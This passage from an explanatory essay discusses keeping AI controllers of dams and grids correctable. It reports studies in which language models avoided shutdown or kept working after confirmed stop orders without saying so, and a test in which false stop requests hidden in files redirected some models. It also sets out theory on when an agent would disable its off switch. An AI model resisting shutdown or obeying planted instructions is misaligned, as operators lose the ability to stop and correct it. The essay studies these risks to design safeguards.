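| Chance that the release is good | Value of acting unasked | Value of asking | Highest error rate at which asking pays |
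|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 − 12ε | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5ε | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1ε | 2% |

An overconfident controller is therefore hard to correct. If the true chance is 80%, the controller estimates it at 99% and the operators are wrong 10% of the time, the controller will act without asking. Acting is worth 4 on average, whereas asking would have been worth 6.8. Delay also makes asking less worthwhile. If waiting for an answer reduces the value of the outcome by 3, as it might during a flood, asking is better than acting immediately only while the operators' error rate is below about 8%.

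Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the operators wrongly block a good release 27% of the time but wrongly allow a bad one 12% of the time, asking them is worth about 5.4. Their assumption seems doubtful in a control room, where the most serious decisions are often the rarest and least practised.

A controller shouldn't always defer to humans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't solve the problem by making a controller as uncertain as possible, because that would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the controller can choose from, and a grid controller may have millions.

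### Objections to both arguments

The off-switch game works only if the controller is uncertain about the thing people need to correct. Soares and colleagues had already described an agent that must maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. It might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The agent has no doubt about the goal itself, which is what people need to correct in this case.

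The controller can also be wrong about the operators. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites Carey's objection that a controller with a false picture of people's judgement or values can remain incorrigible. In the reservoir example, if the operators are wrong only 5% of the time but the controller believes they are wrong 40% of the time, it won't ask them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that if the controller can learn what people want in some other way, it may do best to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

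A controller may also know things the operators don't, such as readings from thousands of sensors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) finds that a limited channel for sharing such information never lowers the expected result under the best policy, but can make the controller defer to the operators less. Better control-room displays are still worth having, but they don't guarantee that a controller will defer more often.

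Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that resistance to shutdown is as hard to avoid as the theory implies. Thorstad examines a result from Thornley, who studies how to build competent agents that shut down on command and don't interfere with the shutdown button. Thornley proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that expects a better outcome from staying on will try to prevent the button from being pressed. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows. Thorstad contrasts this with a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk but drops it when told to. The dog would rather eat the thing, but not once its owner has objected. An AI could in principle have conditional preferences like these.

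Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI will resist shutdown when it is about to cause an existential catastrophe. Far less resistance could be unacceptable at a dam, for example if an agent ignored one stop order in a hundred. The theory also describes idealised agents, so tests on real models are more useful for judging how often AI ignores stop orders.

### Whether current models stop when told

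In one such test, which Thorstad reviews, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that telling three leading models exactly how to shut down removed the behaviour, so confusion about the instructions explains much of the result.

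*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models on coding tasks. It inserted a stop request at various points in recorded work and gave each model a way to check that the request came from its authorised operator. Across 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% or 1.4% of cases, depending on the source of the tasks. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks, while Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.1%.

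When Biyani and colleagues removed the option to check a stop request, Fable 5's rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. They also hid false stop requests in files that the models had to read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32 false requests, and Qwen stopped for none. An agent running a water plant would let an attacker shut down the pumps if it obeyed every stop message, but it might ignore the operator if it distrusted them all.

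Some agents carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, often to finish the task. One agent was warned that its budget was nearly gone and ordered to stop, but treated this as a reason to work faster. On the two benchmark sets, most agents that failed to comply issued their next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

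These were replayed coding tasks, so the rates may not carry over to a grid or a dam. Even so, operators would be unwise to rely on an agent's cooperation when a switch outside the agent can cut its connection to the gates. The switch should require proof of the operator's identity but no reply from the agent. Staff should also test that the switch cuts every connection, since an agent with several tools may have more than one route to the equipment.

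### What takes over after the switch-off

Disconnecting an AI that controls a dam doesn't stop the river, so somebody has to decide in advance whether the gates should close, stay where they are or follow an older rule. Soares and colleagues ask what "shut down" should mean for an AI that is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping its machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking the building down safely would require parts of the AI to run for hours or days.

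The most detailed official advice on stopping, overriding or replacing an AI controller is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes. The guidance recommends having a way to return every AI-run process to conventional automation or manual control. It also recommends that operators set the level of performance below which this happens, and that their emergency procedures explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

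A fallback can stop working without anyone noticing. Suppose a water company keeps its old pump program as a fallback when it installs an AI. Five years later, the town has grown by a fifth, but nobody has updated the program's settings. When staff switch the AI off during a heatwave, the old program pumps too little. Running the old program alongside the AI, with only the AI controlling the pumps, would have shown the growing gap between the old program's output and what the town needed.

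The AI may also have moved the system into conditions that the fallback can't handle. For example, a reservoir's old rule might always leave room for 10 million cubic metres of floodwater. An AI with better forecasts leaves room for only 3 million, because it can release water before a storm arrives. The extra stored water is a benefit while the AI works. But if the AI fails as a storm begins, the old rule takes over with 7 million cubic metres less room than it needs. The limits on the AI should therefore keep the reservoir in states from which the fallback can recover, even if the AI could recover from others. The company gives up some of the AI's benefit every day so that it can safely switch the AI off at any time.

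### Whether people keep the skills to take over

Manual control is a fallback only if somebody still knows how to operate the system. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects evidence from other occupations in which people practised less because a machine did part of the work.

| People | Use of automation | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced endoscopists | 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopy | Rate of detecting precancerous growths 21% lower |
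| Students | Four 90-minute sessions with GPT-4 | Exam scores 17% lower than other students' |
| Airline pilots | Years of mostly automated flying | 38% failed basic tests of situational awareness |

The pilots kept their hand-flying skills fairly well but did worse at keeping track of what the aircraft was doing. Operators need the same skill after taking over a grid. Students whose AI tutor gave hints but no answers suffered no loss. This suggests asking control-room operators for their own judgement before the AI shows its recommendation, at least when there is time.

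None of these people ran a grid, a dam or a fishery, so the figures show that skills can fade but not how fast they would fade in those jobs. The pilot figure is also hard to interpret because Park and colleagues treat a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill.

They combine the evidence in a model of skill:

dH/dt = α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of the work they hand to the AI. The rates of learning and forgetting are α and β. People learn only from work they do themselves, and they learn slowly when they have little skill. If they hand over all the work and forget at 2% a week, the rate that fits the endoscopists, their skill falls by 21% in 12 weeks and would fall by about 65% in a year.

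Skill recovers slowly from a low level. If people take back all the work, rebuilding skill from zero to 50% takes more than three times as long as rebuilding it from 50% to 80%. In a second equation, people hand over more work as the gap between the AI's ability and their own grows. Together, the two equations can produce two stable states, one in which people keep their skills and do the work, and one in which they have lost both. Switching the AI off may then not restore the old arrangement for years, much as reducing fishing can fail to restore a fish stock.

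Park and colleagues estimate that skill collapses once an AI is about 85% as capable as an expert. A utility shouldn't plan around that number. They set each occupation's forgetting rate from a single result, which almost any model could match. Their larger test compares school maths scores in 15 countries with the spread of the internet, but many other things affect those scores. The model also leaves out hiring. A company whose staff have forgotten how to run the pumps can recruit people who know, as long as other companies still train them.

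In simulations, making people do 20% of tasks without AI preserved 92% more skill than the baseline did. That figure is only as reliable as the model behind it, but the performance lost to such practice is easy to estimate. If an AI cuts a cooling system's energy use by 9%, running the system by hand one day in five reduces the saving to about 7%. Operators also need to practice for difficult days, when they most need to take over. A simulator can provide that practice safely if it reproduces the faults they would have to handle.

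Skill loss also weakens the controller's incentive to defer to humans in the off-switch game. In the reservoir example, the controller does better to ask the operators as long as they are wrong less than a third of the time. If lack of practice pushes their error rate above that, the controller would do better to act alone, and the operators would be least able to notice that it was doing so.

### Official guidance and law

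CISA and its partners, nine agencies from seven countries in all, published their voluntary guidance on 3 December 2025. It advises operators to limit active AI control without a human in the loop, and to write contracts that let them disable AI features themselves, which would solve the water company's problem with its supplier. It says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these settings. It also warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Requiring a person to approve each action can prevent that, though monitoring alone may not. The guidance leaves operators to work out how quickly they need to react.

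New York has gone further. On 17 September 2026, its Public Service Commission took up an order requiring utilities to report on their AI operations twice a year. *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026) describes this as one of the first such rules in the country. The regulators' audit covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). Reports every six months could reveal slow changes such as falling staff numbers, though they can't stop a bad decision. They would be most useful if each utility also had to state when it last ran without its AI, and for how long.

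Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. High-risk systems include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. An AI that only forecasts demand or reduces energy costs may fall outside that category, and the list of high-risk uses doesn't cover fishing quotas.

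These duties do not apply yet. The Council of the EU gave final approval to amendments in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments postponed the duties for this group of systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the requirement for human oversight unchanged (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). The whole law is expected to be in effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated to October 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendments mainly delayed them without fixing them.

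For infrastructure, the hardest part of Article 14 to meet may be the requirement for a safe state. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a power grid can't, because supply has to match demand every second. The safety of stopping a grid's AI controller therefore depends on the fallback that takes over.

### Dividing authority by reversibility

Shu and Wei propose keeping some decisions away from AI altogether. An AI would have no authority over irreversible decisions, no direct control of critical resources, and no way to expand its own powers without outside approval. They prove that people then keep the greatest authority. The proof nearly restates the conditions, since an AI that can't make the important decisions doesn't control them. The proposal is attractive because nobody has to show that the AI is always right.

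Taken literally, Shu and Wei's proposal would prohibit some existing uses of AI. It counts energy controls among the critical resources, so an AI could not adjust combustion in a coal plant or halt a hydropower unit, though systems in China already do these things. The proposal also ignores the danger of not acting. When a flood is coming, keeping a gate closed can have consequences as irreversible as opening it, and if the AI may not open the gate, someone else has to be awake and able to do so.

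The larger difficulty is knowing which decisions are irreversible, because the same action can be reversible in one state of the system but not in another. Even with software tools, where the effects are easier to trace, Waghmare and Sufi's two sets of ratings matched in only about half of cases.

Screening each action for irreversibility as it comes up would help, but screening errors add up. Suppose one action in 1,000 is irreversible, and a program catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. A controller that acts every five minutes takes about five weeks to perform 10,000 actions. In that time the program would flag about 509 actions for approval, or 15 a day, and fewer than 2% of them would be irreversible. Operators who see so many false alarms may start approving everything. Even if they don't, the program would have about a 40% chance of missing at least one irreversible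 action.

A more practical rule is to let the AI take an action without asking only when the system is in a state where people have good evidence that they could undo that action. The rule also has to account for how much time there is to ask them.

| | Time to ask a person | No time to ask |
|---|---|---|
| People have shown they can undo it | AI acts within limits and staff check the records | AI acts within limits |
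| Hard to undo, or nobody knows | A person decides | Conventional protection follows rules that people approved beforehand |

The reservoir in the earlier example refills quickly after a mistaken release in the wet season, but too slowly for the farmers in the dry season. The AI could therefore decide releases by itself in the wet season but would need approval for large ones in the dry season. It would also need a limit on the total released over several weeks, because a series of small releases can empty the reservoir too. A separate limit would be needed all year to prevent flooding downstream, because refilling the reservoir doesn't undo a flood.

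This rule still depends on people's knowledge, but it puts unknown cases in the bottom row, so gaps in that knowledge lead to inconvenience rather than danger. The inconvenience could be great in a fishery, where nobody may know whether a given quota is safe to undo. A person would then make nearly every decision, as already happens, and this is manageable because the decision comes up only about once a year.

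The division would also come under pressure over time. Shu and Wei describe how an organisation might first let an AI make recommendations, then carry out low-risk actions, then use more tools, and then handle exceptions. Each step saves money and looks reasonable. Meanwhile, managers cut staff and redesign the displays around the AI's output, until the person who approves its decisions has neither the time nor the information to refuse one. It would help if each extension of authority expired unless somebody renewed it, ideally after staff had run the system without the AI.
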